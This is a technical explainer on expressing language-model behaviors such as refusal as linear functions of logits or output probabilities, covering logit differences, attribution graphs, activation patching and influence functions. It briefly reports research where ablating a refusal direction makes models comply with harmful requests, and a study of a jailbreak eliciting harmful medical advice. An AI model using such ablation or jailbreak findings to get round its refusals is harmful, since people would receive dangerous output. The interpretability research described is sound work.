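# Which safety-relevant behaviors of language models can be written as linear functions of their outputs

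## What does it mean for a behavior to be a linear function of a model's outputs?

A language model is a computer program that responds to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some patterns in its responses matter for safety, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, agrees with users who are wrong (sycophancy), or makes statements that match what it internally represents as true (honesty). Interpretability researchers try to explain these behaviors by what happens inside the model. Many of their methods start from a single number that represents the behavior. Some of these methods are exact only when that number is a linear function of the model's outputs, meaning a weighted sum of the outputs in which the weights don't depend on what the model does.

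"Outputs" can mean the raw scores a model computes for every possible next token, the probabilities it derives from those scores, or the probabilities of complete responses that result from repeatedly sampling the next token. A behavior can be linear in the scores without being linear in the probabilities, and vice versa, but writing on the subject often doesn't distinguish between the two.

### From a prompt to a distribution over responses

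Take the prompt "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" and imagine a model that knows only three tokens: *No*, *Yes* and *Maybe*. (Real vocabularies are much larger; the one in Google's open model *Gemma 2* (2024) has 256,000 entries.) The model gives each token a raw score, its logit. Suppose the logits $z$ are 2 for *No*, 1 for *Yes* and 0 for *Maybe*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

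$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum, the normalizing term $Z$, is 11.11. Dividing each exponential by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A token's log-probability is its logit minus $\log Z$. Since $\log Z$ is 2.41, the three log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logits have an arbitrary baseline. Adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential and the total $Z$ by the same factor.

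To write more than one token, the model draws a token from $p$, appends it to the text and computes new logits. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a language model as a distribution over sequences of tokens, which modern systems compute using logits. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ possible responses of length ten. That is too many to list with their probabilities, but anyone with access to the model can sample from the distribution. The distribution depends on the sampling settings, such as the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. From here on, we assume fixed settings with temperature 1.

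### Two kinds of linearity

A functional is a rule that turns a whole set of outputs into one number. A functional of the logits is logit-linear when it has the form

$$F(z) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

with weights $w_i$ fixed in advance. The simplest useful case is the logit difference, with weight +1 on one token, −1 on another and 0 elsewhere. For *No* against *Yes* in the example it equals 2 − 1 = 1.

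The other kind of linearity concerns the distribution $P$ over complete responses. Give every possible response $y$ a score $s(y)$, and average the scores in proportion to how often the model produces each response:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \sum_y P(y)\, s(y)$$

An expected score multiplies the probability of each output by a fixed score and adds the results, so it is linear in the output distribution. If *No* scores 1, *Maybe* 0.5 and *Yes* 0, the three-token model has an expected score of (1 × 0.665) + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.71. If every score is 0 or 1, the expected score is a frequency, such as the share of responses that are refusals. Both kinds of measure remain linear when averaged over a fixed list of prompts.

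The logit difference has a second reading, in terms of probabilities. Subtract one log-probability from another at the same position:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (z_a - \log Z) - (z_b - \log Z) = z_a - z_b$$

The normalizing term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. In the example, −0.41 minus −1.41 is 1, the logit difference found above. So a person who sees only log-probabilities, as users of commercial models often do, can still compute a logit difference exactly.

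A single log-probability is not a linear function of the logits, because $\log p_a = z_a - \log Z$ and $\log Z$ is a nonlinear function of all the logits. For example, raising the logit of *Maybe* from 0 to 2 lowers the log-probability of *No* by 0.45, but raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the log-probability by 1.31. A linear function would fall by the same amount both times. The difference between the log-probabilities of *No* and *Yes* stays at 1 throughout, because $\log Z$ cancels and leaves only the difference between their logits.

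The output probabilities determine a weighted sum of logits, $F = \sum_i w_i z_i$, if and only if the weights sum to zero. The condition is necessary because adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $F$ by $c \sum_i w_i$. It is sufficient because $z_i = \log p_i + \log Z$, and the $\log Z$ terms cancel when the weights sum to zero. A single logit fails this condition, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda call it a somewhat unprincipled measure, though one that tends to work in practice.

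Measures other than a plain difference also qualify. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, one such measure is the logit of the correct letter minus the average of the other three, with weights 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, use mean-centered logits, which are each token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The toy model's mean-centered logits are 1, 0 and −1, and each is a weighted sum of the original three logits, with weights that add up to zero.

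The log odds of *No* against *Yes* are a difference of two logits, so they are linear in the logits, but the log odds of *No* against all other tokens are not. Computing them requires adding the probabilities of several tokens before taking the logarithm, and the log of a sum does not split into a sum of logits. The same is true of any measure that adds the probabilities of several wordings of one answer.

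The cancellation also means that the logit difference can't show when the model has stopped using either token, because it ignores all the others. Setting the logit of *Maybe* to 10 lowers the probability of *No* to 0.0003 but leaves the difference between *No* and *Yes* at 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a component pushes an option below the average, which is hard to see in probabilities because softmax makes many of them close to zero. Probabilities show how the options compare with the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model will write.

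### The mixture test

One way to test whether a functional is linear in the output distribution is to imagine a third model that flips a fair coin for each request to decide which of two models answers it. The third model's output distribution is an even mixture of the other two, so a linear functional's value for it must be the average of its values for those two. If the coin is biased, the average must be weighted by the coin's probabilities.

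Expected scores pass. If one model refuses 90% of the time and the other 10%, the coin-flip model refuses 50% of the time.

The logit difference between two tokens is not a linear function of a model's output probabilities. Suppose one model gives the two tokens probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and a second gives them (0.5, 0.5). The logit differences are $\log 99 = 4.60$ and 0, so if the function were linear, an equal mixture of the two models would have their average, 2.30. The mixture has probabilities (0.745, 0.255), and its logit difference is 1.07.

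Passing the mixture test is sufficient as well as necessary for a functional to be linear, at least if the functional has a finite value for every distribution. Any distribution is a mixture of models that each always give a single response. If $s(y)$ is the functional's value for the model that always responds with $y$, then applying the test repeatedly shows that its value for any distribution is the average of $s(y)$ weighted by $P(y)$, which is an expected score. A behavior measure that passes the test therefore defines a score for each response, even if nobody designed it that way.

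We can also run the test in logit space by averaging the two models' logits instead of their probabilities. Logits of (4.60, 0) and (0, 0) average to (2.30, 0). The logit difference is now 2.30, exactly halfway between the two models' values, but the probability of the first token is 0.909 rather than the halfway value of 0.745. So the expected score fails this test, although it passed the first one.

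Apart from constants, no functional is both an expected score and a weighted sum of logits. An expected score over a finite set of responses always lies between the lowest and highest scores, while a weighted sum of logits with any nonzero weight is unbounded because logits can be arbitrarily large. The same change inside a model can therefore look large on one scale and negligible on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

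### Whole responses

Refusals and lies usually run over many tokens, so the logit-linear form has to stretch beyond a single position. The log-probability of a complete response is a sum over positions,

$$\log P(y) = \sum_t \left( z_{t,\,y_t} - \log Z_t \right)$$

where the logits and the normalizing term at position $t$ both depend on the prompt and on all earlier tokens of the response. Each position brings its own normalizing term.

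If each word is one token, the difference in log-probability between "I cannot help" and "I will help" can be computed one position at a time. At the first position, the contexts and tokens are the same, so everything cancels. At the second, the context is still the same ("I"), so the normalizing terms cancel and leave the logit of *cannot* minus the logit of *will*, which we take to be 1. At the third, the model computes the logits for *help* in two different contexts, "I cannot" and "I will", so the two totals $Z$ can differ. Suppose *help* has a logit of 3 in both contexts, but a probability of 0.5 after "I cannot" and 0.2 after "I will", where $Z$ is larger. The logits of *help* then cancel, but the normalizing terms add $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ to the log-probability difference, bringing it to 1.92.

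The difference between the log-probabilities of two completions is thus logit-linear only when the completions are identical up to their last token. The earlier rule is stricter for a weighted sum of logits from several positions. The weights must sum to zero within each context, because each context has its own arbitrary baseline. A researcher who wants a logit-linear measure of a long behavior can compare the alternatives at the first token where they differ, but the measure then covers only the model's inclination at that token, not what it does afterward.

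Golowich and colleagues found a looser kind of linearity in whole responses. They built large tables of mean-centered logits from a range of models, with prompts as rows and continuations as columns, and showed that low-rank matrices approximate the tables well. In other words, the log-probability of a continuation is close to an inner product between one vector for the prompt and one for the continuation. This relationship is empirical and approximate. It holds in a compressed description of the prompt, and it does not remove the normalizing terms in the formula above.

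### A ladder of four classes

Beyond expected scores lie quantities that need more than one response at a time. Consider how often a model contradicts itself when someone asks it the same question twice. No single response has a contradiction score; only a pair does. If $c(y, y')$ is 1 when two responses conflict and 0 otherwise, the contradiction rate is

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} P(y)\, P(y')\, c(y, y')$$

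and the probabilities now enter in products of two. The general case, an average over $k$ independent responses scored together, is a polynomial functional of degree $k$. An expected score is the case $k = 1$.

The contradiction rate fails the mixture test. A model that always answers *No* never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always answers *Yes*, but a mixture that chooses between them by a fair coin flip for each answer contradicts itself half the time. If the coin picks the first model with probability $\lambda$, the rate is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is quadratic in $\lambda$, whereas an expected score would be linear.

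Statisticians studied this class long before language models. *On Limiting Distributions Of Estimation Of Central Moments* (Abbasi, 2008) restates a theorem from *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946) that a functional has an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average, exactly when it is an average of this form for some $k$. *Unbiased Estimation in Convex Families* (Bickel and Lehmann, 1969) uses the word "degree" for the smallest number of observations that allows an unbiased estimate. Variance, the standard example of degree 2, is the average of $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$ over two independent draws. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves that fewer than $d$ samples are not in general enough for an unbiased estimate of a polynomial of degree $d$ in the probabilities of a discrete distribution. In work on language models, *Calibration-Aware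 Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates a degree-2 quantity by averaging over all pairs in a sample.

The last class contains all other behaviors. One is whether a model's most common answer is correct, which can change from no to yes when the correct answer's probability rises slightly above another answer's. Ratios, such as the share of harmful responses among those that comply, also belong here. So does entropy, which measures how spread out the responses are. Entropy is the average of $-\log P(y)$, but unlike the fixed scores in an expected score, this quantity depends on the model's own probabilities. Two models that each always give one answer have zero entropy, but an even mixture of them has an entropy of 0.69 if their answers differ.

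| Class | Form | Everyday example | Three-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-linear | weighted sum of logits | how strongly the model favors *No* over *Yes* | 1.0 |
| Expected score | average of a fixed score over single responses | how often it answers *No* | 0.665 |
| Polynomial of degree $k$ | average of a fixed score over $k$ responses taken together | how often two separate askings get different answers ($k = 2$) | 0.49 |
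| Everything else | no such form | whether its most common answer is correct | yes |

The three lower rows all concern the output distribution and are in order of difficulty. The logit-linear class is at the top because it is the most convenient for methods that use the model's internals. But a logit difference is a difference of log probabilities, which has no upper or lower bound, so it can't be written as a polynomial in the probabilities, which is always bounded. Someone who can only sample responses would have to put it under "everything else".

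### Concepts as directions inside the model

Much of the literature uses "linear" in another sense. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its logits (Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish several claims that the phrase covers. One is that adding a vector to a state changes the concept, and another is that a weighted sum of the state's entries measures the concept. The added vector and the vector of weights are different mathematical objects,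 even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length.

A concept can have a direction inside a model without the corresponding behavior being linear in the model's outputs, and the reverse is also possible. One of the counterexamples in the survey by Lee and colleagues is the days of the week, which some models represent internally as points around a circle. The logit of *Monday* minus the logit of *Tuesday* is still logit-linear. The survey also lists studies that found linear directions for refusal, sycophancy and honesty at various depths. These directions affect the output through all the later layers, which are not linear, so finding a direction for refusal, for example, does not give us a weighted sum of logits that measures refusal.

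The two questions do meet at the last layer. As Wiegreffe and colleagues set out, a model computes its logits by taking the final internal state $h$, normalizing it, and multiplying by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_i$ for each token. Write $n(h)$ for the normalized state. Then $z_i = u_i \cdot n(h)$, and

$$\sum_i w_i z_i = \Big( \sum_i w_i u_i \Big) \cdot n(h)$$

The output weights $w_i$ combine the vectors $u_i$ into a single direction, $\sum_i w_i u_i$. For *No* against *Yes*, this direction is $u_{No} - u_{Yes}$. Every logit-linear measure at one position is therefore the dot product of the normalized last state with one direction.

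Adding the same vector to every $u_i$ shifts all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, an invariance that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on. If the weights sum to zero, the direction is unchanged too. However, the direction still depends on the particular model. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) analyze models that have different internal vectors but produce identical next-token distributions. A logit difference has the same value in all of these models, but the direction that yields it may differ.

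The logits are not exactly linear in the last state $h$ because the normalization step divides $h$ by a measure of its own size. Doubling $h$ barely changes $n(h)$, so the logits do not double the way a linear function of $h$ would. The usual solution is to hold the divisor constant at its value from the actual run, which makes the logits linear in $h$.

The size of the error from treating the divisor as fixed depends on the use. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it on 1,000 text sequences in GPT-2 Small, an old and small model. For each attention head (one of the parallel units whose outputs add up to the final state), they calculated the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with a fixed divisor, then compared it with the true change in that logit when the head's output was removed. The two differed on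 average by 49% of the size of the true change. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalization, the gap was zero. The error arises because removing a head changes the divisor, which rescales the whole remaining logit. Baroni and colleagues tested single logits. For a logit difference, only the remaining difference is rescaled, and that may be much smaller.

Other evidence suggests that the direction itself is stable across prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied tasks where all prompts contrast the same two answers. It measured the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the last state, which is the direction in which a small change to the state increases the difference fastest. Under perfect linearity, this gradient would be identical for every prompt. In models that do not cap their logits, the paper found that the gradients share almost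 exactly one direction.

That proviso matters for some current models. Gemma 2 caps each final score $r$ between −30 and 30 by replacing it with $30 \tanh(r/30)$ before softmax, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a new model with a similar cap that follows a different curve. Softmax receives the capped scores, so their differences still equal differences in log-probability, and everything above about logits and probabilities holds for them. But the last-layer direction only determines the gap between two raw scores, and the capped gap also depends on how large those scores are. In Gemma 2, a gap of 10 shrinks to 7.8 when the raw scores are 20 and 10, but only to 9.9 when they are 5 and −5.

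## Which interpretability methods need a linear target, and why?

Some interpretability methods split a target into contributions that add up to it, and these need a target that is linear in the logits. Others estimate effects from a gradient, the slope of the target with respect to something inside the model. These work with any smooth target, but the accuracy of their estimates depends on linearity. A third kind changes something in the model and measures the effect, which works with any numerical target. Researchers often choose logit differences even for this third kind, mainly because of how language models are built.

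### Splitting a logit among components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Its components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each component reads the stream and adds its own output to it, so the final state is a sum of component outputs $c_1 + c_2 + \dots$

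As shown earlier, a logit-linear target $F$ is the dot product of the normalized final state with one direction $d$. If we hold the normalization divisor $s$ fixed, the target splits into one term per component:

$$F = \frac{d \cdot (c_1 + c_2 + \dots)}{s} = \frac{d \cdot c_1}{s} + \frac{d \cdot c_2}{s} + \dots$$

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into a sum of terms, one per model component, and treats each term as that component's contribution. This works because the dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products.

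For a small example, suppose the final state has two entries and comes from three components. A writes (6, 0), B writes (2, 3) and C writes (−1, −2), which add up to (7, 1). The model normalizes by dividing by the root mean square of the entries, which is 5. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 3) for *No* and (0, 5) for *Yes*, so the direction for *No* against *Yes* is (1, −2). A's contribution to the logit difference is (1 × 6 − 2 × 0)/5 = 1.2. The same calculation for the other components and for the single logits gives:

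| Component | Logit of *No* | Logit of *Yes* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| C | −1.4 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

B raises the logit of *No* more than any other component does, but it raises the logit of *Yes* even more, so it lowers the difference between *No* and *Yes*.

Probabilities don't split this way. If the logit of *Maybe* stays at 0, *No* has a probability of 0.665, as before. Removing A, B or C alone (with the divisor still at 5) lowers that probability by 0.29, 0.25 and 0.08. These add up to 0.62, yet removing all three together lowers it by only 0.33. Adding the components one at a time gives changes that sum to the right total, but the size of each change depends on the order. B lowers the probability of *No* by 0.03 if it is added first and raises it by 0.25 if it is added last, whereas its contribution to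 the logit difference is −0.8 in any order.

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so it misses the component's effects through other components. If C wrote (−1, −2) because of something it read from A, then part of C's 0.6 is due to A, but the method attributes all of it to C.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to follow such chains (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The chains are hard to follow because MLPs and attention are nonlinear, so a component's output isn't a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. The researchers removed this nonlinearity in two ways.

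They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. It is made of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to concepts people can recognize. For each prompt, they also froze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the normalization divisors at their values from the original model's run. They then added error terms to make up the remaining difference between the substitute and the original, so the two give identical logits on that prompt.

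With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, equal to the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph's output nodes are the logits of possible next tokens, and their incoming edges are computed in the same way.

The calculation works backward from one vector per output node. For a single token's logit, this is the token's unembedding vector, but the vector for any weighted sum of logits at that position also works, such as $u_{No} - u_{Yes}$. A probability has no such vector, because softmax makes it a nonlinear function of the final state.

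The choice of target affects what the graph contains. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a small research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with *basketball*. Features that respond to "plays" and "sport" raise the logits of *basketball*, *football* and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan lead to others that raise the *basketball* logit and lower the *football* logit. A graph for the *basketball* logit shows both groups. In a graph for the *basketball* logit minus the *football* logit, the effects of the general sport features would cancel to the extent that they raise both logits equally, leaving mostly the effects that depend on Jordan.

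The graph is only an approximate account of cause and effect, even though the contributions add up exactly. Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. When the model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group" to *NDAG*, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted through attention patterns. Features also have activation thresholds, so a large change upstream can switch some on or off in ways that the edges don't predict. The researchers checked the graph's predictions by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the effects on later features. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all effects in the right order.

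Some newer work uses a sum of logits as the target. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation of attribution graphs and uses this to find groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. It freezes the model's nonlinear parts, adds up the logits of the five most likely tokens, and multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of that sum. Once the five tokens are chosen, the target is logit-linear, but its weights are all +1, so they don't sum to zero. A neuron that raises all five logits equally gets a high score, even though it has no effect on the choice among those tokens. *ADAG* also records each neuron's contribution to each of the five logits, so a user who wants a contrast can subtract one contribution from another.

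### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a model's components by intervening on them. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from *Rome* toward *Paris*, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

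Patching only compares a number with and without the patch. Because it takes no gradients and adds up no contributions, the number can be anything, such as a probability, the rank of the correct answer, or a judge score for a complete response.

The choice of metric can still change the conclusion, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One of their experiments concerned an earlier claim that models recall facts mainly in the MLPs at the last token of the subject (the final piece of "Eiffel Tower", for instance). They patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in a similar subject, the ratio was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the subject,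 the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. So with noise, the last token had a larger effect than the middle tokens by probability, but a smaller effect by logit difference.

Nobody knows the true ratio, so this experiment can't show which metric is better. The argument for the logit difference comes from the structure of the transformer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. In a sentence where John appears twice and the right answer is *Mary*, this adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability depends on the other components, because they set the starting probability, so a component can't easily add a fixed amount to a probability.

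Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that were already known to do this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant lowering the probability of the correct name by about 0.027. But that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head had to reduce it almost to zero to be detected. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was not detected. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detected, though the logit difference still revealed both.

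The logit difference can make a patch that merely damages the model look like an improvement, because the corrupted prompt usually makes the model favor the wrong answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an extreme example in which the difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Setting all logits to zero makes the difference 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though the model no longer prefers any token. Checking the two logits separately exposes the problem.

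Heimersheim and Nanda set out how common metrics compare on these points:

| Metric | Continuous | Tracks confidence linearly | Separates the two answers from their shared probability | Can mistake damage for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Single logit | yes | typically | yes | maybe |
| Log-probability | yes | not near probability 1 | no | no |
| Probability | yes | no | no | no |
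| Accuracy and other binary metrics | no | no | no | no |

The "yes" for a single logit in the fourth column seems generous, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a single logit can pick up components that raise many tokens at once, as B does in the example above.

They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but recommend computing several. Their advice also depends on the stage of the research. In a search for relevant components, a binary metric can miss one that contributes a lot without crossing the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. For example, a component may add 2 to the logit difference between refusing and complying without changing a single response. In a test of whether a set of components is enough to produce a behavior, accuracy can be a good choice because it is often what people ultimately care about.

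### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Activation patching requires a separate run for every component tested. Attribution patching, Nanda's faster alternative, estimates the result from a gradient. If $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{corr}}$ are a component's activations on the two prompts, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\Delta F \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

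with the gradient taken on the corrupted prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed to estimate the effect of patching any component. For patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the speedup at about 30,000-fold.

Attribution patching needs a target smooth enough to have a useful gradient. Its estimate is exact if the target changes linearly as the activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value. A target that is linear in the logits removes one source of curvature, but not the other, which is the path from the activation through all the later layers to the logits.

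If a patch changes the logit difference between two tokens linearly from −4 to 4, a gradient estimate of that change is 8, which is correct. The estimate is far too small when the target is the probability of the first token, assuming these are the only two tokens. That probability starts at 0.018, where its slope is 0.0177 per unit of logit difference, so the estimate is 8 × 0.0177 = 0.14, while the true change is 0.96. Integrated gradients reduces this kind of error by averaging the slope at many points along the path, but it requires more passes.

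For a single prompt, the error may not matter. When the target is an increasing function of the logit difference, the chain rule multiplies every component's score by the same slope, so their ranking doesn't change. But the slope varies between prompts, and at even odds it is 0.25, about 14 times the slope in the example. Averaging over many prompts with a probability target therefore gives most of the weight to prompts near even odds, while a logit difference weights all prompts equally.

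Attribution patching can be inaccurate even with a linear target. Nanda compared it with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, using a logit difference as the target throughout. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream, where a patch replaces so much of the state that a linear approximation becomes inaccurate. He recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, which a researcher can then check with activation patching.

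### Tracing behavior to training data

Training-data influence is an estimate of how a target would change if one training example had more or less weight. Retraining the model without each example in turn would give a direct answer, but it costs far too much for a language model. Influence functions approximate the result. For a model with parameters $\theta$ trained on $n$ examples, removing example $x$ changes a target $\phi$ by about

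$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

Here $L(x, \theta)$ is the model's training loss on that example, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The formula uses only the target's gradient, so *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) and *Concept Influence* (2026) require the target to be differentiable but not linear. Even a logit-linear target wouldn't make the formula exact, because the logits are nonlinear functions of the parameters.

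The condition does rule out accuracy. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences teach a model grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher log-probability. A tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change which sentence has the higher log-probability, so the gradient of accuracy is usually zero, and it doesn't exist at the point where the order switches.

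They used a smooth substitute, $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $-\sigma(-m)$. The size of this multiplier is 0.98 for a pair with a margin of −4, but only 0.02 for a pair with a margin of 4. The target therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. The margin itself would have weighted all pairs equally, so the researchers had a reason to prefer a nonlinear target here.

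Retraining showed that Dai and colleagues could use the differentiable substitute to find data that affected accuracy, the measure they cared about. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. Accuracy on new pairs fell a median of about 12 percentage points further than when they removed similar sentences at random.

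An expected score doesn't need a substitute of this kind, even if each response scores only 0 or 1. Each response's score is fixed, but its probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the expected score does too. For example, a model's refusal rate over sampled responses has a gradient, but the verdict on its single most likely response does not.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether contrasting two sentences finds relevant training data better than using a single sentence. They trained models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical phenomenon to determine where the models had learned it. They then ranked training sentences in two ways. The first ranking used each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself". The second subtracted its influence on the incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". Because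 the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, the second ranking amounts to using the difference in log-probability as the target, apart from a rescaling of each gradient.

The two rankings were similar for two of the four phenomena and for facts such as which city is a country's capital. For reflexives like *himself* and for words like *anymore* that normally need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough. Its log-probability depends on every word in it, and the contrast cancels much of what the two sentences share. Even with the contrast, at most 30% of the ten top-ranked sentences for reflexives in the largest model contained the phenomenon, while a standard keyword search found it every time. Many of the others were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" might be.

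Sindlinger and colleagues also compared using the total log-probability of each sentence with using the average per token to decide whether a model had learned a phenomenon. Both are weighted sums of the same token log-probabilities, but they can give very different results. On the pairs with words like *anymore*, the model with the least training data scored 34% by the total and 81% by the average. The grammatical sentence in these pairs is longer because it includes the negation, and each extra token lowers the total. The choice affected which test sentences entered the analysis but not the influence target, and the ranking of the influence methods stayed the same. Averaging is also biased, because it depends on how the model splits words into tokens. In these models *only* is two tokens and *even* is one, which can affect a comparison between them for reasons unrelated to grammar.

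## Can refusal be written as a linear function of logits?

Refusal seems to be the easiest safety behavior to write as a linear function of logits, because many models begin nearly all their refusals with the same few words. A natural function is the logit of a token that typically starts a refusal minus the logit of one that typically starts a compliant answer. This difference measures refusal better when the model uses few openings and when the opening determines whether the rest of the response is a refusal.

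### The refusal metric

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 chat models and found a direction in each one's residual stream that controls refusal. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. To find each direction, the researchers had to compare many candidates. Generating full responses for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a quicker substitute that needs only the logits for the first token of the response.

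For each model family, they listed the tokens $R$ that most often begin a refusal. The total probability of these tokens is $P_R$, and the refusal metric is its log odds:

$$\log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R} = \log \sum_{i \in R} p_i - \log \sum_{j \notin R} p_j$$

The metric is zero when the model is equally likely to begin with a refusal token or with any other token. In four of the five model families, the list of refusal tokens has only one entry, such as *I* for "I cannot". The list for the Qwen models has two, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

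$P_R$ is an expected score, in which a response scores 1 if its first token is on the list and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in the output distribution. The log odds are not, but they come closer to being linear in the logits. Substituting the softmax formula for each probability makes $\log Z$ cancel:

$$\log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R} = \log \sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i} - \log \sum_{j \notin R} e^{z_j}$$

Each term on the right is a log-sum-exp, which behaves like a smooth maximum. For a group of $n$ tokens whose largest logit is $M$,

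$$M \;\le\; \log \sum_i e^{z_i} \;\le\; M + \log n$$

because the sum of the exponentials is at least $e^M$ and at most $n e^M$. The log-sum-exp is close to $M$ when one token dominates the group, and equals $M + \log n$ when all the logits are equal. In general it exceeds $M$ by $-\log s$, where $s$ is the leading token's share of the group's probability. That gap is 0.11 if the leader has 90% of the group's probability and 0.69 if it has half.

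Suppose a model has five tokens, and *I* and *As* are the refusal openers. The logits on two prompts are:

| | *I* | *As* | *Here* | *Sure* | *The* | *I* minus *Here* | Refusal metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Prompt 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.92 |

On the first prompt, *I* and *Here* have most of the probability in their groups, so the refusal metric almost equals the difference between their logits. On the second, three compliant openers each have a logit of 4. Their log-sum-exp is 4 + log 3 = 5.10, and the metric is less than half the logit difference.

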